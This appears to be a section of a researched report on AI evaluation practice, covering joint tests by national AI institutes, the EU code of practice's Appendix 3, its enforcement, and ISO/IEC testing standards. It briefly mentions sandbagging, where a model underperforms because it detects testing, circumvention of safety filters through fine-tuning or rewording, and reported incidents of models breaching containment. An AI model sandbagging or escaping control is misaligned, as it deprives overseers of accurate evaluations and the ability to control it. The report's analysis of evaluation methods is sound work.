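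The June results agree much better than Baek and colleagues suggest when they stress how hard the scores were to reproduce. In five of the six comparisons, the institutes differ by less than five points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 to 60 runs at each institute. The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios. It was fully safe in at least 98% of runs at both institutes, but fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of South Korea's. On correctness, it was the best of the three models in Singapore and the worst in South Korea.

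Two institutes can also get similar totals but different results on individual scenarios, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows. On one of Singapore's scenarios, the handover of files to new employees, model C succeeded in 80% of South Korea's runs but no more than 40% of Singapore's. It did better in Singapore's runs than in South Korea's on other scenarios, so the two totals were only three points apart.

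The institutes left out any safety check that the agent had not reached, because an agent that never sends an email, for example, can't leak anything in one. In South Korea's January runs, this removed 82% of the checks for model C. The model's safety score of 59.6% is close to Singapore's 63.5%, but it is based on 47 checks, compared with 293 for Singapore's.

### What agreement between laboratories can establish

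When two institutes build their software separately and get the same score, a programming error in one of them is unlikely to explain the score. But the institutes can't detect an error they share by comparing scores. South Korea and Singapore used one model both to judge the agents and to play the human user. When people checked a tenth of the January runs, they disagreed with the judge's safety verdicts 18% of the time at both institutes. If the judge made the same mistakes in both places, those mistakes would have been reproducible.

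A reproducible score may also not be valid. The American and Singaporean scores on GSM8K agree to within 0.2 points, and they would agree just as closely if the model had memorised the problems during training. Similarly, the agreement among Regnault's air thermometers did not show that they measured temperature correctly. To find out whether the Korean and Singaporean scenarios measure the risk of leaks at work, someone would have to compare the scores with what the same agents do in real offices.

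### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In December 2025 the Network's members met researchers and companies in San Diego. In February 2026 they published eight areas of consensus, which UK AISI described as "not exhaustive".

| Area | What members agreed | What they left to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Decide what an evaluation is for before running it | Which objectives are worth testing |
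| Transparency | Report methods and reasons so that others can repeat the work | How much detail to give |
| Type of performance | Test best-case performance or expected use, depending on the objective | Which one suits a given objective |
| Quality assurance | Look for serious faults, for example by reading transcripts | How many transcripts to read |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation and its elicitation separately | The format |
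| Headline findings | Make them understandable to non-specialists | How far to simplify |
| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and make the conditions realistic | Which uncertainty, and how realistic |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance varies between them | Which ones to test |

Few people would dispute that objectives should be clear and findings understandable, so the members' agreement on those points is weak evidence that they know something about AI. The members' own tests support other points. In the pilot, the institutes found the cause of Singapore's low score by reading transcripts and sharing code. The gap between the English and Yoruba results gave them a reason to test more languages.

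None of the eight points would have settled the differences in the pilot. The British and American institutes could both have followed all eight and still reported 73 and 83 on SQuAD2.0.

The five open questions concern harder choices:

- Should an evaluator start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm? Some do, but others simply run public benchmarks that don't measure risk.
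- What should evaluators with limited money and time do first?
- What should they publish, and what should they keep secret because it could help criminals?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should they test a whole AI system?

Members thus agreed on transparency but not on what to disclose. UK AISI reports a consensus that evaluators should test whole systems, but no agreement on how to do so.

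#### Two accounts of one consensus

The British and American institutes described the result differently. UK AISI wrote of "growing agreement on core evaluation principles" and presented the Network's work as a way to build trust and encourage adoption. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and presented it largely as an American achievement. It said that its own centre, CAISI, had founded the Network and that the consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft NIST AI 800-2. NIST also said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, in addition to the previously stated aim of promoting American values.

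The eight points show little sign of a national interest. The advice on languages and cultures arguably helps non-English-speaking countries most. As with the zero drafts, supplying an early text may bring more influence. CAISI had published its draft two weeks before NIST announced the consensus, and the Network's guidance builds on it. When the three texts agree, a reader should not count them as three independent opinions.

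NIST also described the consensus as covering automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers. UK AISI did not limit the eight areas this way. When the members wrote their guidance, they adopted the narrower scope.

### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests on language models. It covers multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It also does not cover designing new tests or measuring a model's propensities (how it tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do).

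Within that scope, the members give much more definite advice than they did in February. Evaluators should always grade different models the same way, but may adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it can do at its best. They should check an automatic judge against human grades on a representative sample, run each item several times and keep full logs. They should also record which company hosted the model, because two hosts can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. An evaluator facing the same choice of prompt as the British and American institutes would now have to report and justify it, though either choice would still be acceptable.

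The members set no limit on how often a judge can disagree with human graders. In the third exercise, the judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks. Under the guidance, an evaluator could find a rate of 30%, report it and still use the judge.

#### How to divide the test items

The guidance is most specific about elicitation. Evaluators should divide a benchmark into three separate sets:

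1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only.

Probability theory supports choosing a prompt on one set of questions and measuring the model's score on another. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly with any of them. The best of the ten will score about 80% by luck, so reporting that figure would overstate the model's accuracy by about ten points. On 50 new questions, the chosen prompt will average 70%.

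The percentages are a convention. In a footnote, the members call them a rule of thumb and say that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. For example, an evaluator with 100,000 questions does not need to use 70,000 of them to develop prompts.

With a small benchmark, the same rule makes the results much less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so an evaluation set containing a quarter of them would have about 50. If a model scores 70% with one attempt at each question, the margin of error in estimating its score on other questions of the same kind rises from 6.4 points with the full benchmark to nearly 13 with the smaller set.

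The rule can also make institutes' results harder to compare. The members tell evaluators to split a benchmark themselves if it doesn't come already split. Two institutes that each drew 50 GPQA questions at random would mostly test the model on different questions. Even with identical software, their scores would differ by more than ten points about one time in five. They could avoid this by publishing a common split, or at least by agreeing on one before a joint test.

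#### More detail about less

Between February and July, the members agreed in more detail on a smaller part of the subject. The guidance contains no advice on testing across languages and cultures, although this was one of the eight points and the nine members had worked on it in two exercises. It also excludes agents, except where the general advice applies to them, and has no section on writing for non-specialists. Its bibliography lists 27 works but none of the joint exercises.

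The members say in the text that they don't know which items evaluators with few resources should test first, or whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. They refer readers to a paper in *Science* on proportionality, co-written by staff of the EU's AI Office. The paper examines how evaluators can learn enough about risks without imposing an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

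The narrower scope was probably sensible, because new evaluators are likely to run automated tests first and the members' methods were most settled for those tests. But a government worried about AI agents that leak data or break into networks would find little in the guidance about how to test for either.

### Answers from single members

The Network left several of the open questions to individual members, who published separate posts. According to UK AISI's summary of the post on priorities, the French institute recommends that evaluators first ask what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then run quick tests to see whether a longer investigation is worthwhile.

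In the Canadian institute's post, ISED recommends openness by default, including a statement of any conflict of interest, and says "almost all" evaluations should report confidence intervals. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's formula. ISED warns that a second model scoring 87 may not be better, because the two intervals overlap, though a question-by-question comparison could still show a difference between the models.

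The Canadian post recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. It also recommends that evaluators withhold dangerous material and, to limit contamination, a large share of their test questions. Withholding questions conflicts with the February agreement that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, because a university, for example, could not repeat a test whose questions are secret. The post suggests that the Network's own institutes are well placed to keep such questions. That would give outsiders another reason to want proof that the institutes get the same results as each other. The post also calls for templates flexible enough to cover different kinds of evaluation.

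Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to use a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory. Since no universal pass mark exists, they can list failures that are unacceptable however rare, such as a leaked password, and fix each one before release. For everything else they can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job.

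The Singaporean authors acknowledge that results from such tests are hard to compare, because each test is designed for one product and its users. They call for shared reporting standards but don't claim to have them. The members planned to write joint guidance on further topics after their July meeting in Seoul, with particular attention to agents.

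## "State of the art" and "scientific rigour" in the EU code of practice

The Network's guidance is optional, but companies that offer the most powerful models in the EU have a legal duty to evaluate them. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the Act does not list any.

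When legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, they had no settled list of evaluation methods to include because researchers had not agreed which protocols were valid. Any benchmark named in the Act would also have become outdated quickly, as GSM8K did within about three years. The EU would have had to amend the Act each time this happened, and the Act had taken more than three years to pass.

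It is also hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because a standards committee can take three years to agree on one, and it may be out of date by then. The Act provides for a code of practice in the interim. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes it as a bridge until harmonised standards for these models exist, and companies can use it to show that they comply.

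### Who wrote the code

In autumn 2024 the European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. Three working groups, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, contributed to the safety chapter. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and allows civil society, academics and other companies to support the process, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission counted more than 1,000 participants.

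The participants commented on successive drafts, and the chairs decided what to accept, without a ballot like those in ISO/IEC. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in it (EPRS, 2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

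The code therefore rests on the judgment of a few experts who had read a great many comments, not on a consensus of either kind. In a statement published with the text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had made "difficult trade-offs" and worked under "challenging legal constraints". Readers can't tell whether the chairs chose a given clause because they thought it was scientifically best or because it was the most they could get.

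The Commission has described the code's authorship in two ways. When the third draft appeared in March 2025, the Commission stressed that independent experts had written it, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, calling the final text "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Both descriptions are partly true, but the second gives readers less reason to treat the code as a summary of the science.

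Earlier drafts of the code contained key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office definite criteria for checking a company's conduct. The final version omits them, so much depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The first draft, as quoted by the news site The Decoder, also required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by testers "such as" the AI Office and suitable third parties. In the final version, companies must find outside evaluators themselves, although the AI Office has a separate legal power to run its own tests.

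Industry groups had objected to "burdensome" external assessments, according to Slaughter and May. The drafters kept the requirement but added exceptions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had sent in recommendations, welcomed the result.

### What Appendix 3 asks for

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter sets the rules for evaluations in the full risk assessment that a company must complete before releasing a model, but not for the quicker checks it runs during development. Evaluations in the full assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three qualities.

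| Quality | Definition | Ways to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from flaws of method | Large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, keeping test questions out of the training data |
| External validity | Results are "suitably calibrated" to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world |
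| Reproducibility | The same data, code, techniques and conditions give consistent results | Repetition by independent third parties, or secure release of data and code to the AI Office |

The code's examples of internal validity include measuring statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose 20% of novices can break into a practice network alone and 40% can do it with the model's help. A study with 20 novices in each group would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. To find one 80% of the time, the company would need about 80 in each group. To detect a rise from 20% to 60% equally often, it would need only about 23 in each group. Statistics can give the number of participants once someone has chosen how large an effect matters, and the code leaves that choice to the company.

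The code's examples of external validity are weaker. A company could give its model a quiz on software flaws, carefully document how the quiz differs from a real attack, and claim to have followed the code's suggestion. Its documentation would be honest but would omit what Kane called extrapolation, the step from quiz scores to real attacks. The code's definition of external validity still allows the AI Office to ask for evidence of this step, since a score that doesn't predict real attacks is a poor proxy for them.

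The EU code of practice defines reproducibility more narrowly than metrology does. Under the EU definition, the gap between South Korea's and Singapore's scores in their first joint round would not count against the test, because the two institutes used different software. A company can meet the definition by handing over its software, even if another laboratory that wrote its own would get a very different score. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues for the more demanding aim of making the requirements specific enough that an evaluator in one country can produce results that a regulator in another can interpret.

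#### Elicitation and safeguards

Companies must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, so that a test doesn't understate what the model can do. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it detects that it is being tested. The appendix requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and to give the model tools like those it will have in use.

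The first minimum depends on who the attackers are, and the company describes them in its own risk scenarios. A few simple prompts may be enough to match a lone amateur, but a criminal group would write special software and pay for thousands of attempts. The code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an attacker roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Appendix 3 has no equivalent description, so two companies could test similar models against very different attackers.

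A company must also test its safeguards, and the more it relies on them, the more thorough the tests must be. For example, if a company accepts that its model could help a hacker but argues that a filter blocks such requests, it must find out how often people can get round the filter, including by fine-tuning the model or rewording their requests.

#### The people who run the tests

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The appendix lists three "indicative" qualifications:

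- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk, if it is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Teams should also have enough computing power, staff and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough time too, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days in most cases.

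Besides running its own tests, a company must have independent external evaluators test the model. "Independent" means that they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and that it does not control their conclusions. One of the two exceptions applies if the company searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

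The other exception covers a model that is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". The new model may score at most negligibly higher than the reference on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having been assessed under the code, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The cut-off date is a convention that saves companies from reassessing every old model, but it also lets them use the absence of known problems in place of a test result.

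### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

The glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best for assessing and reducing that risk. The regulated companies, of which the chairs expected only 5 to 15, therefore decide what counts as best practice. If they all tested a model's hacking ability with a single attempt per task and considered this the best method, it would be best practice, even if university researchers had shown that it understated the danger.

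The definition has some merit, because these companies have the models, the computing power and most of the experience of testing at this scale, and a method that several rivals use probably works in practice. But the companies also pay for the tests and gain from passing them. On Boaz Miller's account of consensus, this shared interest is a reason not to treat their agreement as a sign of knowledge.

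The drafters seem to have seen the problem, because they require evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Research from universities and government institutes counts towards it, whether or not the companies accept the findings. An opening recital allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. Elsewhere in the code, many measures only have to be "appropriate", and best practice can meet that standard.

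Taken literally, the definition of the state of the art excludes any method that all providers have adopted, because that method has become best practice. This makes sense for elicitation, where techniques improve from month to month, but not for confidence intervals. A company that uses Wilson's formula has no reason to replace it just because its competitors use it too. The code tells readers to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which should prevent the most unreasonable applications.

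When the company plans its tests, it makes the first decision about which methods are at the forefront. The AI Office can disagree, and if the dispute led to a fine, the EU's Court of Justice could review it. The field has no agreed list of leading methods for them to consult. Researchers might agree that one way of prompting a model gets better results than another, because an experiment can show this. They are less likely to agree on whether a week of expert red-teaming is more advanced than a large automated test, since the two reveal different things.

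Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody makes them disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

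Her complaint is too strong when applied to signatories. They must keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and show these to the AI Office on request. They must also explain in a report why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But the public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so a researcher who thinks a company has misjudged the state of the art might never learn which method it used.

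The company also sets its own threshold for acceptable risk. For each main risk, it defines levels based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached, and explains which levels it considers acceptable. The levels must be measurable and the decision must include a safety margin, but the code specifies neither the levels nor the size of the margin. Two companies could therefore run equally rigorous tests, get the same result and reach opposite decisions about release.

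### Scientific method, numbers and credentials

| Provision | What it rests on | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test questions out of training data | General method: a remembered answer doesn't show ability | Little |
| Repeat tests and read the records | General method, and the institutes' experience in joint tests | How many repeats and records |
| Measure statistical power | Statistics | The smallest effect worth detecting |
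| Match the elicitation of likely attackers | Logic: a weaker effort can't support a claim about them | Which attackers to consider |
| A PhD or three years' experience | A plausible belief that training improves tests | The credential and the number |
| At least 20 business days for an evaluation | Practical judgment | The number |
| A delay of at most 30 business days before outside evaluators publish findings | A compromise between openness and security | The number, which companies may exceed in exceptional cases |

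The first four provisions would be good advice in almost any experimental science. They are also the easiest for a company to meet in form only, because "large enough" and "multiple times" set no minimum. The last three are easier to check but less well justified. The code cites no study for the 20 days, and 18 or 25 would probably have worked as well.

The best argument for such a number is that a common minimum removes part of the reason to rush a release, which companies can't easily do alone. Each might be willing to give evaluators four weeks if its competitors did the same, but a company that waits while a rival releases its model may lose customers. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, quotes Virkkunen as saying that competition is now so fierce that companies may release products they have not tested enough.

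Specifying a number also puts the burden of explanation on the company. If the code asked only for "adequate" time, a company could allow five days and leave the AI Office to prove that this was too few. With 20 days in the text, a company that allowed less would have to explain why its case is unusual. Outside evaluators, who often depend on the company's goodwill for access, can also cite the figure when they negotiate.

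The minimum could become the norm. A study that recruits 160 novices, trains them and watches them work could easily take longer than four weeks, yet a manager might see no reason to pay for more than 20 days. The AI Office could reply that the code asks for "at least" 20 days and says this is enough only for "most" risks and methods. If evaluators kept finding serious problems in their sixth week, that would also show that 20 days is too short for that kind of test.

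The credentials are harder to defend as a measure of quality, since someone with a PhD has learned to do research but may still design a poor hacking test. However, any one of the three qualifications is enough, and none is strictly compulsory, so the list does little harm to a skilled tester without a degree. It mainly stops a company from assigning the work to people just because they are available.

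These figures can improve only if someone revises the text. The chairs asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, perhaps every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also wanted a procedure for emergency changes in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as the technology changes.

### How companies have applied the code

By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha had signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed. Meta announced its refusal eight days after the code was published, according to *AI Act* (2025) by the law firm UGGC Avocats. The four companies that did not sign must still obey Article 55, but they have to show in some other way that their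 tests reflect the state of the art.

Signatories send the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which describes how they manage risk, and a report on each model before its release. Most of this detail stays with the AI Office, so outsiders can't easily compare how two companies interpret Appendix 3.

The signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make sure they apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on the real use of models could complement pre-release tests. Such data could help a company check the external validity of its tests by showing whether the results had predicted what happened after release.

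The AI Office also took a position on "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept a danger because other available models already pose it. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that companies may use them only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This is a judgment about acceptable risk, which Appendix 3 could not have supplied. It also shows how the taskforce might affect best practice. The companies taking part are largely those whose acceptance defines best practice, but the regulator leads the discussion.

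### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training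 data. Virkkunen said the safety group included about ten companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that the requests came weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories.

Virkkunen also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines on how to conduct external evaluations. These guidelines could matter more in practice than the glossary, because a company that ignores them will have trouble claiming that its tests are state of the art. Independent researchers would need to read them to judge whether the AI Office has correctly identified the forefront.

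The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes evaluation methods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Its lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In the autumn the panel contributed questions to further requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which the companies had lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to disclose every time a model had breached containment and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments. If a model escaped when the company's tests had given no reason to expect it, that would be direct evidence against the tests' external validity.

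#### Asking experts where the forefront is

The AI Office is working on a more detailed standard for outside evaluators than the one in Appendix 3. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports positive feedback and some concerns, and states that the AI Office's views may change as the field develops. The participants suggested criteria for financial independence, which the code leaves vague. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer might be formally separate from it but still fear losing the contract.

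The AI Office had chosen organisations with experience of evaluating models, and these have the relevant knowledge. But some may hope to be hired as evaluators, and they would gain from criteria that suit their own staff. Best practice has the same problem on a larger scale, although in this case the AI Office makes the final decision.

The European Commission's guidance on other parts of the code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets the measures on who must manage risk within a company and compares them with best practices from other safety-critical industries. This use of "best practices" is sensible but wider than the glossary's definition, which counts only what providers of these AI models accept.

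In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on the current state of the art in embedded evaluation. In this kind of evaluation, outsiders work inside a company for a long period with access much like an employee's. The workshop's questions include how long evaluators should stay, what a company may remove from their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. Experience with past evaluations could help answer the first question, but the other two are mainly about how far the public should have to rely on the company's word.

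## ISO/IEC and European standards, and what a finding of conformity shows

The public relies less on a company's word when an outsider has checked the company against a published standard, but how much less depends on what the standard covers. ISO and IEC have written standards on how a company manages its AI, plans its tests and calculates a score, but a company could follow all of them and still sell a model that does its job badly.

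### The 42119 series

The ISO/IEC documents on testing AI share the number 42119. They grew out of 29119, a series on testing software of any kind. ISO/IEC added a technical report on AI testing to the older series in 2020. Its successor, registered in February 2022, seems to have become part 2 of the new series. When SC 7, the software engineering committee, proposed another part of 29119 on machine learning, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the AI committee, objected that the proposal overlapped with its own project. The two committees prepared part 2 of 42119 together.

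| Part | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Second final draft, dated 2026 |
| 7 | Red-teaming | Approved project, as of August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of systems that answer text prompts with text | Working group's draft, as of June 2026 |

All four are technical specifications, not full international standards. The latest entries for the unfinished parts are ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for part 3; *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, for part 7; and ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*.

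Singapore proposed part 8. The proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, calls present methods "fragmented" and reports that model developers increasingly want a standard. According to SmartCitiesWorld, which covered the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, the aim is results that testers can reproduce and compare. But under the proposal, the standard would not specify quantities such as a minimum number of prompts.

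Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 500. A laboratory that sends 50 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, while one that sends 5,000 will almost certainly see several. Both could conform to part 8 under the proposal, which doesn't set a number of prompts. That omission is defensible, because a chatbot for medical advice needs a more thorough search than one for recipes. But nobody could compare the two results unless both laboratories reported how many prompts they used.

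MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that makes AI benchmarks, is helping to write part 8, including its guidance on what makes a benchmark useful. It openly says it is taking part because "standards are made by those in the room". It also reports that parts 2 and 3 cite its benchmarks as examples. The consortium has more experience building benchmarks than most delegates, but it also gains if buyers take a citation for an endorsement.

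### What part 2 asks of a tester

Take a company that sells software for screening job applications. The software reads each application and rejects those it rates as weak. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the company's testers would proceed roughly as follows:

1. They list what could go wrong with the data, the model, its inputs and outputs, and the way the company develops and runs it. One risk is that the software rejects good applicants who took a few years off to raise children.
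2. They estimate how serious and how likely each problem is, combine the two into a level of exposure, and rank the risks.
3. They decide how to deal with each risk, and choose tests for those that testing can reduce.
4. They test small units of code, then the data, the model, the connections between components and the whole system. Finally, they check whether the system is acceptable to its users.
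5. They document the plans and results as 29119 prescribes.

The central obligations concern this procedure. Testers "shall" follow the test processes and documentation rules of 29119 and "shall" determine an appropriate treatment for each risk that testing can address. ISO/IEC allow that it is sometimes best to accept the risk, transfer it to someone else or prepare a contingency plan instead of testing. The company could therefore write down the risk to parents, accept it and claim conformity. An assessor who disagreed would have to argue that acceptance was inappropriate.

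Some of the advice is better supported, such as keeping test data separate from training data. ISO/IEC also warn that "ground truth", the label that testers treat as the right answer, may not match reality. If the labels record whom managers hired in the past, which psychologists would call a poor criterion, the software could match every label and still repeat the managers' unfair decisions.

Other SC 42 documents concern particular measures. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists projects including ISO/IEC 25059, a model of the qualities an AI system can have, a document on how well programs classify (now TS 4213), and a series on the robustness of neural networks. Such definitions prevent a lot of confusion. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 100 of them are suitable, and the software passes 70 suitable and 90 unsuitable applicants. Without an agreed definition, its "success rate" could be 88%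 (applicants classified correctly), 70% (suitable applicants passed) or about 44% (passed applicants who are suitable).

| Measure | What it counts | The software | A program that rejects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right decisions among all decisions | 88% | 90% |
| Recall | Suitable applicants who pass | 70% | 0% |
| Precision | Suitable people among those who pass | 44% | Undefined |

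Laboratories that use the same formulas will calculate the same figures from the same data, but the formulas don't determine which figure matters or how high it should be. A vendor could correctly advertise 88% accuracy for software that would be more accurate if it rejected everybody.

### A certified company whose model fails

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, is a management-system standard covering the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on organisational practice with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems.

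ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets rules for certifiers. They may not advise a client on managing its AI or carry out its internal audits, even under another name. They must also have insurance or similar cover for breaches of a client's organisational obligations that arise from failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. ISO/IEC expressly distinguish this cover from product liability.

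Suppose the screening company holds a 42001 certificate. It has a policy on fairness, a list of risks, a testing stage before each release and a log of complaints. A newspaper then discovers that the software rejects suitable applicants with career breaks twice as often as other suitable applicants. The company had tested for differences by sex and ethnic group, but nobody had thought of career breaks.

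The certificate may still have been correct. The management system covers validation of algorithms, so the auditor would have asked whether the company tests its models and looked at records. The auditor would not normally repeat the tests or choose new ones. If the company now investigates, corrects the software and adds career breaks to its list of risks, its management system is working as intended. But if the company had ignored complaints about career breaks for a year, the certifier has reason to suspend the certificate.

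A 42001 certificate is therefore better evidence of how a company will respond to a failure than of how often its software fails. A rival without a certificate might sell a better product. An assessor would need a separate product scheme to certify the software, though ISO/IEC allow such a scheme to use the 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests. A buyer who sees "ISO certified" in an advertisement may not know whether the certificate covers the company's management or its software.

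A standard for cycle helmets, by contrast, can specify how hard to strike the helmet and how much of the shock may reach the head, so a buyer learns something about the helmet from a pass. Part 2 of the 42119 series is between the two kinds of standard. It covers testing, but an assessor who confirmed conformity would mainly be confirming that the company had planned its tests around risks and documented them.

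### How a standard creates a presumption of compliance

In the EU, following a harmonised standard can change a company's legal position. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* explains. Many words in the requirements are open to interpretation, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected standards to guide companies on what counts as "effective" human oversight and which statistical properties make data "appropriate".

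In May 2023, according to The European Files, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects. Six concern the system itself: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logging, information for users and human oversight. The other four concern how the provider manages data, risk and quality, and how an assessor checks compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks that it reflects the Act, and the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it, with an annex that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the law. After that, regulators must presume that a system which complies with the standard meets the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise.

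If the screening company had followed a cited standard on data quality, it would be up to the authority to show that the company's data were inappropriate, perhaps by using the newspaper's discovery. The presumption is a procedural rule about who must prove what, and it adds no evidence about the software. It is currently unavailable for the most powerful general-purpose models, because the standards being developed concern high-risk systems and a code of practice doesn't create such a presumption.

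A 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption either. The Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard on that subject, prEN 18286.

#### Late standards and later deadlines

This mismatch helps explain why the European standards are late. The committee responsible, JTC 21, can save time by adopting ISO/IEC texts where they fit the Act, but it has had to write much of the material itself. It also had to address fundamental rights, which product safety committees had rarely covered, and find wording that companies, unions and consumer groups would all accept.

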